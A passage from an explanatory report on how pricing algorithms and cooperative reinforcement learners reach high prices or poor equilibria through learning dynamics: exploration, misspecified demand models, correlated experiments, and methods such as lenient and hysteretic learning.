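where Q(*a*) is the action's estimate and T is a "temperature". At a high temperature the choice is almost random, and as the temperature falls the program increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues think that the temperature fell too fast for the programs to learn properly. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, blame the rule itself. It rarely tries actions with low estimates, which in their view makes it harder for two programs to leave a collusive outcome than to enter one. Asker and colleagues reproduced the result in a game where firms choose quantities, and found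 that the difference between asynchronous and synchronous updating matters there as well.

### How patience inflates the estimates

Calvano and colleagues concluded that memoryless programs learn to price competitively if they explore at random. Xu and Zhao found that this holds only when the programs are also impatient. They simulated two sellers with no costs that chose among ten prices from 0.1 to 1, and the cheaper seller again got the whole market. When the programs ignored future profits (δ = 0), the average final price was never above 0.20. When they gave future profits nearly as much weight as current ones (δ = 0.95), it was above 0.69 for every learning rate up to 0.8.

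Patience affects what a program without memory learns, even though it should make no difference when the program faces the same situation in every period. Each update adds the program's best current estimate, multiplied by the patience parameter δ, to the profit just earned. While the programs choose mostly at random, this pulls the estimates for all prices up to about the same level, which was 6.5 in the simulations with δ = 0.95.

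An estimate of 6.5 is too high for the low prices. A steady profit of *p* per period is worth *p* ÷ (1 − δ), or 20*p*, so a price has to earn about 0.33 per period to justify that estimate. Any price below 0.33 earns too little even if the seller wins the whole market. The programs undercut each other until they reach these prices, their estimates for the low prices fall, and both jump back up to higher prices. Xu and Zhao call this a bilateral rebound. If the programs land on different prices, the undercutting starts again. If they land on the same price, each gets half the market, and any price above 0.65 then earns enough to keep its estimate above all the others. Once exploration has faded, the programs stay at that price.

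To check this explanation, Xu and Zhao raised the lowest price the programs could charge. When it was above roughly 0.33, the programs undercut each other down to the lowest price and stayed there. Without this limit, a forced price cut did not start a price war, and both programs soon returned to the high price. The deviation test would classify this as spurious collusion, although customers still pay the high price.

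### Estimates that slide along a border

The programs described so far settle on one price. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that programs can also keep switching between prices and still charge the high one most of the time. In their game, each of two players can keep two dollars or put them into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and then divided equally. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both contribute than if neither does. When *g* is 4/3, the payoffs match those in the payoff table apart from the units, and contributing corresponds to charging the high price.

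The programs were Q-learners without memory that kept exploring at a constant rate. In the terms of the payoff table, they go through a cycle:

1. Both charge the high price. Now and then one of them undercuts the other at random and earns 3, so the estimate for the low price slowly climbs until it passes the estimate for the high price.
2. One program switches to the low price. The other now earns 0 with the high price, quickly lowers its estimate for it, and follows.
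3. Both charge the low price and earn 1. The estimate for the low price falls fast, because both programs revise it in almost every period. The estimate for the high price hardly moves, because they rarely try it, so it still reflects the time when both charged it.
4. The estimate for the low price drops below the estimate for the high price. Both programs switch back at nearly the same time and earn 2 again, which confirms the estimate for the high price.

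Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the programs' estimates become linked even though the programs explore independently. To analyse it mathematically, the researchers made each update smaller and the updates more frequent. The cycles then shrink until the estimates for the high and low prices are equal. If the low-price estimate rises above the high-price one, both programs charge the low price, and the low-price estimate drops. If it drops below the high-price one, random undercutting raises it again. The two estimates therefore stay equal as they change, until they settle at a point where the programs charge the high price at least half of the time.

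Coupling can last only if the programs explore little enough. If each program acts at random with probability ε, the resting point on the border exists only when

ε < 1 − √((2 − *g*) ÷ *g*)

The limit is about 29 per cent for the payoff table, where *g* = 4/3, and about 67 per cent when *g* = 1.8, where undercutting brings only a small gain. Researchers usually set ε to 10 per cent or less.

The programs get stuck because each one revises its estimates for different prices at different speeds. With an ε of 10 per cent, a program revises the estimate for its preferred price in 95 per cent of periods and the estimate for the other price in only 5 per cent. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program that revises all its estimates at the same speed, as in synchronous updating, will learn the better action in any game where one action is always better, as long as every combination of the rivals'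 actions keeps occurring. The greedy programs in the experiments of Asker and colleagues are at the opposite extreme, because they revised only the estimate for the price they charged.

The proof that coupling occurs assumes that both programs start with the same estimates. Xu and Zhao object that the mechanism depends on this symmetry, without which the programs might not return to the high price together. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated programs that started with different estimates. The programs behaved chaotically, but they spent about as much time on the high price as the theory predicts.

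### Which algorithms fall into step

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied bandit algorithms, which, like Q-learning, learn from trial and error. These algorithms are standard tools for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and they estimate the value of an action by averaging everything it has earned so far. The programs played games like the one in the payoff table with no information about the other player, not even that there was one.

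What such a program learns depends on how often its rival happened to do the same thing at the same time. Let *h* be the share of its high-price periods in which the rival also charged the high price, and *l* the share of its low-price periods in which the rival also charged the low price. In the payoff table, the high price has then earned 2*h* on average and the low price 3 − 2*l*. The program prefers the high price if 2*h* is larger, which means if

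*h* + *l* > 1.5

If two programs always set the same price, *h* and *l* are both 1, so *h* + *l* = 2 and both programs choose the high price. If the rival's choices don't depend on the program's own, *h* + *l* = 1 and the program chooses the low price.

Douglas and colleagues say that two programs have learned to collude if, from some point on, both have a higher estimate for the high price. Whether this happens depends on how much randomness their algorithm contains:

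| How both programs choose | Example | Do they learn to collude? |
|---|---|---|
| With a constant amount of randomness | Exploring with a fixed probability | Never, in the long run |
| At random at first, but less and less or not at all later | Testing prices for a set time and then keeping the best one | Sometimes |
| Without any randomness, using the same algorithm | Upper confidence bound | Always |

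The upper confidence bound algorithm adds a bonus to its estimate of each action, with larger bonuses for actions the program has tried less often. In Haupt and Narayanan's study of risky actions, such a bonus removed the preference for safety. The bonus does not help here, because two identical programs give the neglected price the same bonus, try it in the same period, and still learn nothing about undercutting.

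The programs do not have to be identical for this to happen. When Douglas and colleagues gave the two programs bonuses of different sizes, 41.3 per cent of 73,000 simulated games still ended in collusion. When one program started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7 per cent of 71,000 games did. Small changes in the payoffs or settings could change whether the programs colluded. In a more realistic pricing game, the same algorithm learned to charge the highest possible price when demand was steady, but generally a much lower one when demand was noisy. Noise therefore makes lockstep less likely, although it makes over-pruning worse.

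More exploration makes collusion less likely among programs that test prices at random for a set number of periods and then commit to one. With the payoffs of the table, an approximation by Douglas and colleagues puts the probability of collusion at about 29 per cent after 10 test periods and below 1 per cent after 40. But in other games, programs whose exploration faded gradually often learned to collude even when it faded very slowly. Collusion was likely when charging the low price together earned less than about a quarter of what charging the high price together did, with payoffs measured from the worst outcome. While such programs compete, they often charge the low price at the same time, which raises *l* and makes the low price look worse than it would be for a seller that undercut alone.

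Douglas and colleagues present these findings as a challenge to Banchio and Mantegazza, who hold that more exploration makes collusion less likely. The two studies also seem to contradict each other on constant exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza find that it allows coupling at an ε of 10 per cent, while Douglas and colleagues find that it rules out collusion. The difference in how the programs weight past results can explain this. Douglas and colleagues' programs use a plain average, in which the hundredth result counts for one hundredth. If a program tries one price 19 times as often as another, each new result for the rarer price counts 19 times as much, so both estimates move at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling disappears under this condition, but their Q-learners use a constant α and do not meet it.

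### Whether enough learning always ends it

If a single undercut can break the lockstep, programs that never stop exploring should eventually escape it. Xu and Zhao prove this for a broad class of games that includes the payoff table and price competition between two sellers. They study memoryless Q-learners that explore at a constant rate. As that rate approaches zero, so does the share of time the programs spend away from the strict Nash equilibrium in the very long run. An equilibrium is strict if a player that deviates alone always loses by it. Xu and Zhao therefore see high prices in simulations as a sign of insufficient learning.

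The proof relies on counting how many random actions it takes to leave each resting state. Suppose both sellers charge the low price and have learned what the high price earns against it. If one of them tries the high price, it earns 0 and returns to the low price, so leaving this state takes at least two random actions. Every other resting state can lead to this one through single random actions, with time to settle after each. When exploration is rare, two random actions close together are far rarer than one, so the programs spend nearly all their time at the low price.

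This is compatible with the lasting cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza found, because their analysis makes each update vanishingly small while exploration continues at a fixed rate, so one lucky undercut changes almost nothing. Xu and Zhao instead keep the update size fixed, make exploration rare, and let the programs run for as long as necessary.

That wait may be too long to matter in practice. Xu and Zhao ran simulations with constant exploration in which each program explored at least 10,000 times on average. Prices were close to competitive when δ was below about 0.75, but the average price was still above 0.55 when δ was above 0.8. They attributed the higher prices to their limited computing time. An owner who trains a program for a limited time faces the same problem.

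Abada and Lambin (2023) also trace high prices to a lack of exploration, in an experiment with programs that manage energy storage. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) describe this work as an argument that fading exploration is a key cause of apparent collusion, and that even the punishments researchers have observed may be by-products of learning. They tested whether high prices survive when exploration doesn't fade. Their Q-learners had a one-period memory and constant learning and exploration rates (α and ε), so the programs never settled on one strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time the programs spent on each.

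For some payoffs and settings, the programs cooperated more often than they competed. They used a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. If one seller undercuts the other, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price. This is a threat that a program without memory could not carry out. The experiment shows that high prices can persist despite constant exploration if the programs can punish, but it does not contradict the proof by Xu and Zhao, who leave open what happens when programs have memory.

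### When sellers change prices at different times

In almost all of these experiments, both programs choose a new price at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested staggered pricing, where sellers change their prices at different times. (They call this "asynchronous", but it has nothing to do with how many estimates a program revises.) In their model, each seller changes its price at random times, and with probability *q* the other seller changes its price at the same moment. Price changes are all simultaneous at *q* = 1 and independent at *q* = 0.

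Memoryless Q-learners with constant exploration earned clearly more than the competitive profit when *q* was high and barely more when it was low. In another experiment, with only two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues let the programs make 100,000 simultaneous price changes, then switched them to staggered ones. Before the switch, the programs went through the cycles of coupling. After it, their estimates sank, and they charged the low price most of the time.

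Staggering interrupts the cycle when both programs would return to the high price. When one program switches from the low price to the high price, the other is still charging the low price. The first program earns nothing at the high price, lowers its estimate for that price, and returns to the low price.

Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that concern about spurious collusion is exaggerated for markets where nothing makes sellers change their prices together. Retailers, for example, often change a price because of their own stock or the number of visitors to their own website, so they have little reason to do so at the same time. In repeated auctions, however, all bidders have to act at once, so the conditions for coupling are present from the start. The experiment also covers only programs that keep exploring, so it does not show what would happen with the optimistic programs that Asker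 and colleagues studied, which stop trying other prices altogether.

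## How do sellers that ignore each other end up with high prices?

The programs in the previous section kept a separate estimate for every price. Many firms use simpler software that fits a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charges the price that the curve predicts will be most profitable. Each sale updates the whole curve, so no single price keeps an outdated estimate. But the curve often leaves out rivals' prices, which also affect sales, and statisticians call a model with such an omission misspecified. The harm from this omission depends on whether the sellers' prices have moved together in the past.

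### One regression, two outcomes

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells

*d* = 2.5 − *p* + 0.4*q*

units per period, where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.10 units of sales. If its rival raises its price by the same amount, 0.04 units come back.

If its rival charges *q*, a seller earns the most by charging (2.5 + 0.4*q*) ÷ 2, its best response. When both sellers do this, both charge 2.5 ÷ 1.6 = 1.5625 and earn about 2.44 each. This is the competitive benchmark. If both charge the same price *p*, each sells 2.5 − 0.6*p*, and their joint profit is highest when *p* is 2.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.083. At this price, the cartel benchmark, each earns about 2.60.

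Now suppose that each seller knows nothing of this and fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. It has tried 1.90 and 2.10. The table shows what it finds if its rival's price averaged 2.00 in both cases, and what it finds if its rival charged the same price as it did:

| | Sales at 1.90 | Sales at 2.10 | Fitted line | Most profitable price on that line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices varied independently | 1.40 | 1.20 | 3.3 − *p* | 1.65 |
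| Prices moved together | 1.36 | 1.24 | 2.5 − 0.6*p* | 2.083 |

When the two sellers' prices vary independently, the seller finds the true slope of −1, and 1.65 is its best response to a rival that charges 2.00. If both sellers move to 1.65 and run new independent experiments there, they next choose 1.58, then 1.57, and approach the competitive price of 1.5625 even though their model is wrong.

When the sellers' prices move together, a price increase drives away fewer customers because the rival has become more expensive too. The seller's regression omits the rival's price, so customers appear less sensitive to price than they are. The seller estimates a slope of −0.6 and therefore charges the cartel price.

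The seller's sales then seem to confirm its estimate. Its estimated demand line predicts sales of 1.25 at a price of 2.083, and the seller does sell that amount. According to the line, cutting the price to 1.67 would lower its profit from 2.60 to 2.50. In fact, if the rival stayed at 2.083, the cut would raise the seller's profit to 2.78.

Most cases lie between these two. Let *r* be the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price. It measures how much higher the rival's price has tended to be when the seller's own price was higher by 1. The fitted slope is then −1 + 0.4*r*, and two sellers with the same *r* come to rest at

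*p* = 2.5 ÷ (1.6 − 0.4*r*)

This gives 1.5625 when *r* is 0, about 1.79 when it is 0.5, and 2.083 when it is 1. If the prices have tended to move in opposite directions, *r* is negative and the sellers end up charging less than the competitive price.

### The conjecture that competition was already in the data

Specialists in revenue management, the practice of adjusting prices to demand, have long used models without rivals. Some of them conjectured that the omission did little harm, since the sales data came from a competitive market and would therefore reflect competition anyway. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined this conjecture mathematically for two sellers. (The economist Alan Kirman had studied sellers that wrongly act as monopolists as early as 1975.)

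Cooper and colleagues found that the outcome depends on what the sellers know at the start. Suppose both sellers in the example charge 2.00 and sell 1.3 units. If they know the true slope of −1 and estimate only the intercept, they get 3.3 and charge 1.65, moving toward the competitive price. If they know the true intercept of 2.5 and estimate only the slope, they get −0.6 and charge the cartel price. If they know neither, prices can settle at many levels, depending on the first few prices charged. They also showed that sellers can earn more with the faulty model than they would at the competitive benchmark.

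The conjecture is therefore right in some cases and badly wrong in others. Sellers usually know neither number, and for them the result shows which prices can last but not which are likely. How likely each price is depends on how the sellers' prices become correlated.

### How experiments line up without contact

Correlation can arise from the way a program experiments. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers that used a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm. Each program tracked the average profit from each of 91 possible prices, and neither observed the other's price. The competitive price was 0.40 and the cartel price was 0.80. The researchers ran 500 simulations of two million periods at each setting and looked at the last 1,000 periods.

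The study varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much a single price experiment reveals. Before noise was added, profits never exceeded about 0.3. Noise could raise or lower them by up to 10 at the lowest ratio and by up to 0.1 at the highest.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs in which the prices ended within one cent of each other | Share of attainable profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
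| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

The last column compares each seller's profit with what it could have earned by responding as well as possible to the other's prices. Where experiments were most informative, the sellers earned almost a fifth less than that. More accurate data made them worse at finding their best price, although a single seller running the same algorithm for both products found the cartel price more reliably as the noise fell.

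Like the lockstep programs on the payoff table, these programs choose at random only to break ties, so any lasting differences between them must come from noise in their profits. Hansen and colleagues prove that with two prices and no noise, the programs end up charging the same price even if they start with different ones. If one starts with the high price and the other with the low one, they swap prices in the second period. Their records are then identical, so they charge the same price from the third period onwards.

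Two further experiments support the view that correlation causes the high prices. In the first, both programs chose a random price in 1 per cent of periods and the price with the best average in the rest, and the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. In the second, one program copied the other's price in real time, and prices were close to a single monopolist's at every noise level.

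The algebra in the paper's online appendix shows that the sellers underestimate own-price sensitivity, although the abstract says they "overestimate the own price sensitivity". The confusion comes from the minus sign, because −0.6 is a higher number than −1 but means that customers care less about price.

### Shared timetables

Sellers may also experiment at the same time for practical reasons, several of which Light and Wang (2026) list in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*. Online marketplaces limit how often software may request and update prices, so sellers change them in batches, often on the hour or at night. Firms that sell repricing software may update many clients' prices on one schedule. A shift in demand can lead many programs to start experimenting again at once, and many prices change together on sale days such as Black Friday.

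In Light and Wang's model, each seller tests small changes around its current price, fits a line to the results, moves part of the way to the price that looks best, and repeats. Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to a conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each seller sets its price as if its rivals would follow its price changes to some fixed degree. In the two-seller example, that degree is *r*. A seller with an *r* of 1 prices as if its rival would copy every change, although its software contains no theory of how rivals react.

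If the experiments are independent, or if every seller includes all its rivals' prices in its estimates, *r* has no effect and prices converge to the competitive level. If small sellers observe a large seller's price but not one another's, positively correlated experiments can push prices below the competitive level, because the remaining correlation between the small sellers' prices may be negative once the estimate accounts for the large seller's price.

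### When independent experiments are not enough

So far, independent experiments have always led to competitive prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that prices can be higher if sellers stop experimenting. In the paper's model, each seller first charges random prices around some average, independently of the others. It then stops experimenting, and in every period it fits a line to its whole history and charges the price that looks best.

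The correlation then comes from the adjustment that follows the experiments. Suppose both sellers in the example explore around 2.00 for 100 periods, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their prices happen to be exactly uncorrelated. Each finds the true slope and charges 1.65. This single period in which both prices are unusually low is enough to make the prices positively correlated. The fitted slope becomes −0.96, and the next price is 1.68 instead of something closer to 1.5625. The following prices, 1.70 and 1.72, are still below each seller's own average, so they add to the correlation.

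The key step in the proof shows that the two prices stay on the same side of their past averages, so the correlation lasts. When both sellers charge less than their own averages, neither can be the first to cross back above it, because the other's falling average keeps lowering its estimated demand.

Prices end up above the competitive level if every seller explores above its best response to the others' average price, or if every seller explores below its best response. In the example, sellers exploring around 1.80 and 2.20 meet this condition because their best responses are 1.69 and 1.61, respectively. Sellers exploring around 1.50 and 2.20 do not, because 1.50 is below the best response to 2.20, while 2.20 is above the best response to 1.50. Roughly, sellers must start with similar prices that are all above or all below the competitive price.

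For sellers that explore around the same average, Baek and colleagues work out the final price when exploration is slight and the sellers then optimise for a very long time:

| Both sellers explore around | Final price in the example |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5625 | 2.083 |
| Between 1.5625 and 2.083 | The price they explored around |
| More than 2.083 | 2.083 |

Starting too low has the largest effect. Both sellers then raise their prices together, and their prices become so correlated that they continue past the competitive price to the cartel price. Starting exactly at the competitive price doesn't prevent this in practice. In simulations of a similar market with starting prices just below that level, about a quarter of the runs stayed near it, while the rest went close to the cartel price. More random variation during exploration brings final prices closer to the competitive level, because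 the later shared movement then makes up a smaller part of each seller's record.

How often sellers meet the condition depends on how they choose their starting prices. Baek and colleagues assume that these prices cluster, with two sellers choosing at random from a wide band and any others choosing between those two prices. For demand like that in the example, two sellers then have at least a 40 per cent chance of meeting the condition, and this minimum rises to about 44 per cent as the number of sellers grows. In the experiments of Asker and colleagues, by contrast, additional sellers soon restored competition. Sellers in Baek and colleagues' model only have to adjust their prices in the same direction, not arrive at the same price.

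The researchers also simulated rented homes in the Boston area, using survey data on 801 representative rentals and 920 households. They treated each rental as a separate firm and set its costs so that the observed rents were the competitive benchmark. Cartel rents were about 25 per cent above this benchmark. After 50 periods of exploration and 450 of optimisation, the median rent was above the benchmark for most of the starting levels tested, which ranged from 20 per cent below the observed rents to 30 per cent above them. Much of the increase came within the first 50 periods of optimisation. The researchers assumed that the observed rents were competitive, so the simulation cannot show whether real landlords' software has already raised them.

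*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion (2024)* describes a model in which high prices come in episodes because the correlation between firms' prices does not last. Each firm estimates how its rivals' prices move with its own. If random shocks push prices up together, the firms estimate a stronger link and raise their prices further, which strengthens the estimate again. Near the cartel price, they have no reason to go higher. Once prices stop rising together, the estimated link weakens, the firms begin to undercut each other, and prices return to the competitive level.

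### What continued experimenting changes

In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers stop experimenting after the first phase. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers that keep experimenting by adding a small random change to every price. These sellers still fit a line to all past data. Wu and Zeevi call sellers "oblivious" if they leave out rivals' prices and "informed" if they include them. They simulated several markets, including the one in the example.

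The standard advice for a seller that really is alone is to keep experimenting with its price but make the changes smaller over time. When two oblivious sellers do this, their average prices settle, but at a level that differs from run to run. Some runs end near 1.5625, some near 2.083 and others in between. The level varies because, under the formula for the resting price, each of these prices is stable for some value of *r*, and *r* depends on chance events in the early periods.

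When both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one reduced them much more slowly than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level and near-cartel prices disappeared. Wu and Zeevi therefore call the high prices "brittle" and doubt that sellers would experiment so similarly without coordinating.

This does not quite refute Baek and colleagues, whose proof allows one seller to explore more than another in the opening phase. Wu and Zeevi's analysis needs a stronger asymmetry to protect competition, with one seller's price variation outgrowing the other's without limit. Two sellers that run different trials and then both stop are still at risk of ending up with high prices.

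A seller that experiments far more than its rival gains an advantage. The variance of its own price is the denominator of *r*, so its *r* shrinks towards 0 and its estimated slope becomes correct. It can then respond well to its rival, while the rival's estimate generally stays wrong. Wu and Zeevi measure this advantage by regret, the profit a seller misses by not responding in the best way to the prices its rivals actually charged. They argue that each seller will try to experiment more than the others, until all of them experiment at a constant rate.

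Prices then converge to the competitive level, apart from the random changes. The proof requires experiments that are strong relative to the effect of the missing prices. In 18 simulated markets that fell far short of this requirement, the estimates still converged, so the result seems to hold more widely. But constant experimenting lowers profits. In the example, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduce each seller's profit by 0.01 per period, which puts Δ at about −0.06.

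The argument that sellers will compete to experiment more is the weaker part of the analysis, because sellers can see their profit in their records but not their regret. Two oblivious sellers charging 2.083 earn more than they would under competition and have no obvious reason to experiment more.

### Whether firms would keep the faulty software

Wu and Zeevi also ask which type of software a firm would choose. Informed sellers learn the true demand curve and can gradually stop experimenting, so in the long run they earn the competitive profit (Δ = 0), whatever software their rivals use. Oblivious sellers that keep experimenting earn slightly less in every case. Each firm therefore does better with the informed version, and the only stable outcome is for all firms to use it.

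The comparison assumes that oblivious sellers experiment constantly. If they have stopped and both charge 2.083, a seller that switches to informed software would cut its price to 1.67 and earn 2.78 instead of 2.60. Its rival, still at 2.083, would earn only 2.26, less than under competition. Because the rival's line gives equal weight to every past period, a rival with a long history would react slowly, and the first seller could keep its advantage for some time. This supports Calvano and colleagues' expectation that firms soon abandon software that fails to optimise.

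Three things could delay the switch. First, the owner may not notice the error, because the line's forecasts stay accurate until the seller varies its price at random and its rival does not follow. Second, the seller may be unable to get the necessary data. Light and Wang point out that a seller on Amazon may compete with other websites and local shops whose prices it cannot track. Third, they give examples in which observing more rivals lowers a seller's revenue, though this cannot happen when the only options are to include all rivals or none. Wu and Zeevi acknowledge that they leave out partial information and the cost of obtaining it.

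Third, an owner may understand the error and keep it. The seller that switches gains about 0.17 per period while its rival adjusts, but if both then end up at 1.5625, it permanently earns 0.16 less per period than before. An owner who looks far enough ahead may therefore prefer that both sellers stay ignorant, and Hansen and colleagues note that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". The owner would then be using the program's learning error as a strategy.

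## Why do agents with a shared goal settle for a poor result?

Agents that all receive the same reward can settle for a poor result because each agent judges an action by what happened while its partners were behaving in a particular way. They have no motive to do badly, since when a team of robots does badly, so do its owner and every robot in it. This differs from the case of sellers, whose high prices might be suspected of having a motive because sellers can profit from each other's learning errors.

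### The climbing game

The standard example comes from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff shown:

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action | Column player: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
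| Row player: second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row player: third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both choose their first action. But the agents don't know the table, and each begins by trying actions at random. Against a random partner, the row player averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 from its three actions, and the column player averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore first settle on their third action and earn 5.

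From there they improve one at a time. While the column player keeps to its third action, the row player discovers that its second action earns 6. The row player switches, and the column player then discovers that its second action earns 7. Neither can now do better alone, because switching to the first action would turn 7 into −30. The learners that Claus and Boutilier simulated took this path and stayed at 7.

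Agents with a shared goal can settle for a poor result because of relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines this as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because their actions in the worse one do better against arbitrary actions by their partners. It can happen without a large penalty for failing to coordinate. In one of the paper's examples, the payoffs are 10, 0, 0 in the first row, 0, 5, 6 in the second and 0, 6, 7 in the third. The rows average 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so the agents tend to end up at 7 instead of 10.

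This failure requires at least three actions per agent. If the climbing game had only its first two actions, a mismatch would bring a penalty of 30 whichever one an agent had chosen, and the payoff of 11 would make the first action look better. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) equates relative overgeneralisation with risk dominance, the game theorists' term for an equilibrium that is safer when an agent is unsure what the others will do. That fits the climbing game only loosely, because the safe third actions are not an equilibrium, though they determine where the climb begins and therefore where it ends.

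### Why exploring alone does not help

An agent stuck at a payoff of 7 is right that switching alone would bring a large loss, unlike a seller stuck at a high price, who is wrong about what it would earn by undercutting and would learn this after a few tries. Suppose each agent picks an action at random in 10 per cent of rounds and otherwise chooses its second action. When the row player tries its first action, its partner plays the second action 93 per cent of the time, so the first action earns about −28 on average. More experience only makes the agent's estimate of this average more precise.

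The agents discover the payoff of 11 only if both try their first action in the same round, which happens about once in 900 rounds. Sellers that experimented in step ended up with high prices, but here the team needs to experiment in step. Larger teams also face what *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) calls alter-exploration, in which one agent's experiments disturb what the others learn. If eight agents each explore 10 per cent of the time, at least one is exploring in 57 per cent of rounds.

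Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed their partner's actions and kept a separate estimate for every combination of actions. These agents could learn that a better combination existed, but in practice they did little better than agents that could not observe their partner, because each still chose the best response to what its partner had usually done. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner almost surely reach some equilibrium if their exploration fades in a suitable way, but they did not prove which one.

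They then let the better-informed agents give extra weight to the best result an action could bring. They tested this in a game with two outcomes worth 10, a safe outcome worth 2 and a penalty of 10 if the agents aimed for different 10s. Agents that considered only the best case did poorly because they couldn't agree on which 10 to aim for. Agents that also took account of their partner's past choices reached a 10 every time.

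### Discounting bad news

An agent that cannot see its partner's actions can allow for the partner's mistakes by giving less weight to bad results. Hysteretic learning, which dates from 2007, does this with two learning rates. The agent revises its estimate at the usual rate α when a result is better than the estimate, and at a smaller rate β when it is worse.

The table shows the values at which the column player's estimates settle in the climbing game if its partner chooses at random and both learning rates are small. One column of the table is for a modified game, in which the reward when both players choose their second action is 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7.

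| β ÷ α | First action | Second action, steady payoff | Second action, noisy payoff | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary learning) | −6.3 | −7.7 | −7.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.05 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 5.7 |

When payoffs are steady, the correction works if the agent gives worse-than-expected rewards less than about a seventh of the weight it gives better-than-expected ones. But too low a ratio can mislead the agent if payoffs are noisy. At 0.05, the lucky payoffs of 14 make the second action look best, although it averages only 7 when both agents choose it. Without knowing the payoffs in advance, the designer has to choose a ratio low enough that the partner's mistakes don't put the agent off a good action, and high enough that lucky payoffs don't make a worse one look better. Matignon and colleagues explain that the agent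 can't sort this out for itself because it sees only the reward, and a different reward for the same action may come from noise, a partner's experiment or a lasting change in the partner's behaviour.

Lenient learning changes the weights over time. At first, the agent judges each action by the best results it has brought, assuming that its partners are still choosing poorly. It then gradually shifts to judging each action by its average result. This removes the lasting bias towards lucky results, but the timing matters. If leniency ends before the partners have settled on their first actions, the −30s count again. If lucky 14s have already led both agents to choose their second actions, learning the true average of 7 may come too late, because an agent that switched alone would now get 37 less. In Wei and Luke's comparison with five other algorithms, their lenient method was in the top group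 more often than any other.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes such methods as ways of selecting an equilibrium, not as improvements in learning. The table supports this view. At a ratio of 0.1, the agent values its first action at 6.7, although the true average against a random partner is −6.3. It reaches the better outcome by erring in the opposite direction to over-pruning.

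### Larger teams and neural networks

Neural networks have not removed the problem. *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) found it both in methods that estimate the value of actions and in methods that adjust the agents' behaviour directly. Researchers still use the climbing game as a test. For example, *QSIM* (2026) uses it and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at its safer outcomes.

Joint training lets agents pool what they know, but it can still lead to a poor result. A common approach, value factorisation, trains a team together so that its members can later act separately. It approximates the payoff of each combination of actions by combining a separate score for each agent. In the simplest versions, a higher individual score can never lower the team's score. This lets each agent pick its own highest-scoring action without consulting the others, but it also means the formula cannot properly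 represent an action that is excellent or terrible depending on what a partner does.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on a hunting task. Eight agents chased prey that took at least two of them to catch, and a lone attempt brought a punishment. With no punishment, every method did well. As the punishment rose to 2 and then 5, agents trained with most existing methods stopped trying to catch anything and scored about 0. This is what the averages would predict. For example, if a joint catch earned 10 and a lone attempt lost 5, trying would earn more than 0 on average only if another agent joined in more than a third of the time.

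Tao and colleagues' own method succeeded even at the highest punishment. In each round, after the team has settled on a solution, the method subtracts that solution's payoff from every other payoff and sets anything below zero to zero. In the climbing game, a team that had settled at 7 would next see a table with a 4 in place of the 11 and zeros everywhere else. With the penalties gone, nothing would deter the agents from choosing the best outcome.

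The method can favour the good combination only after the agents have tried it. Tao and colleagues also generated random games in which only a few combinations had positive payoffs. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 combinations were good, and the method always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 combinations were good. The method still did better than the other methods, but rewards were too rare for it to succeed reliably.

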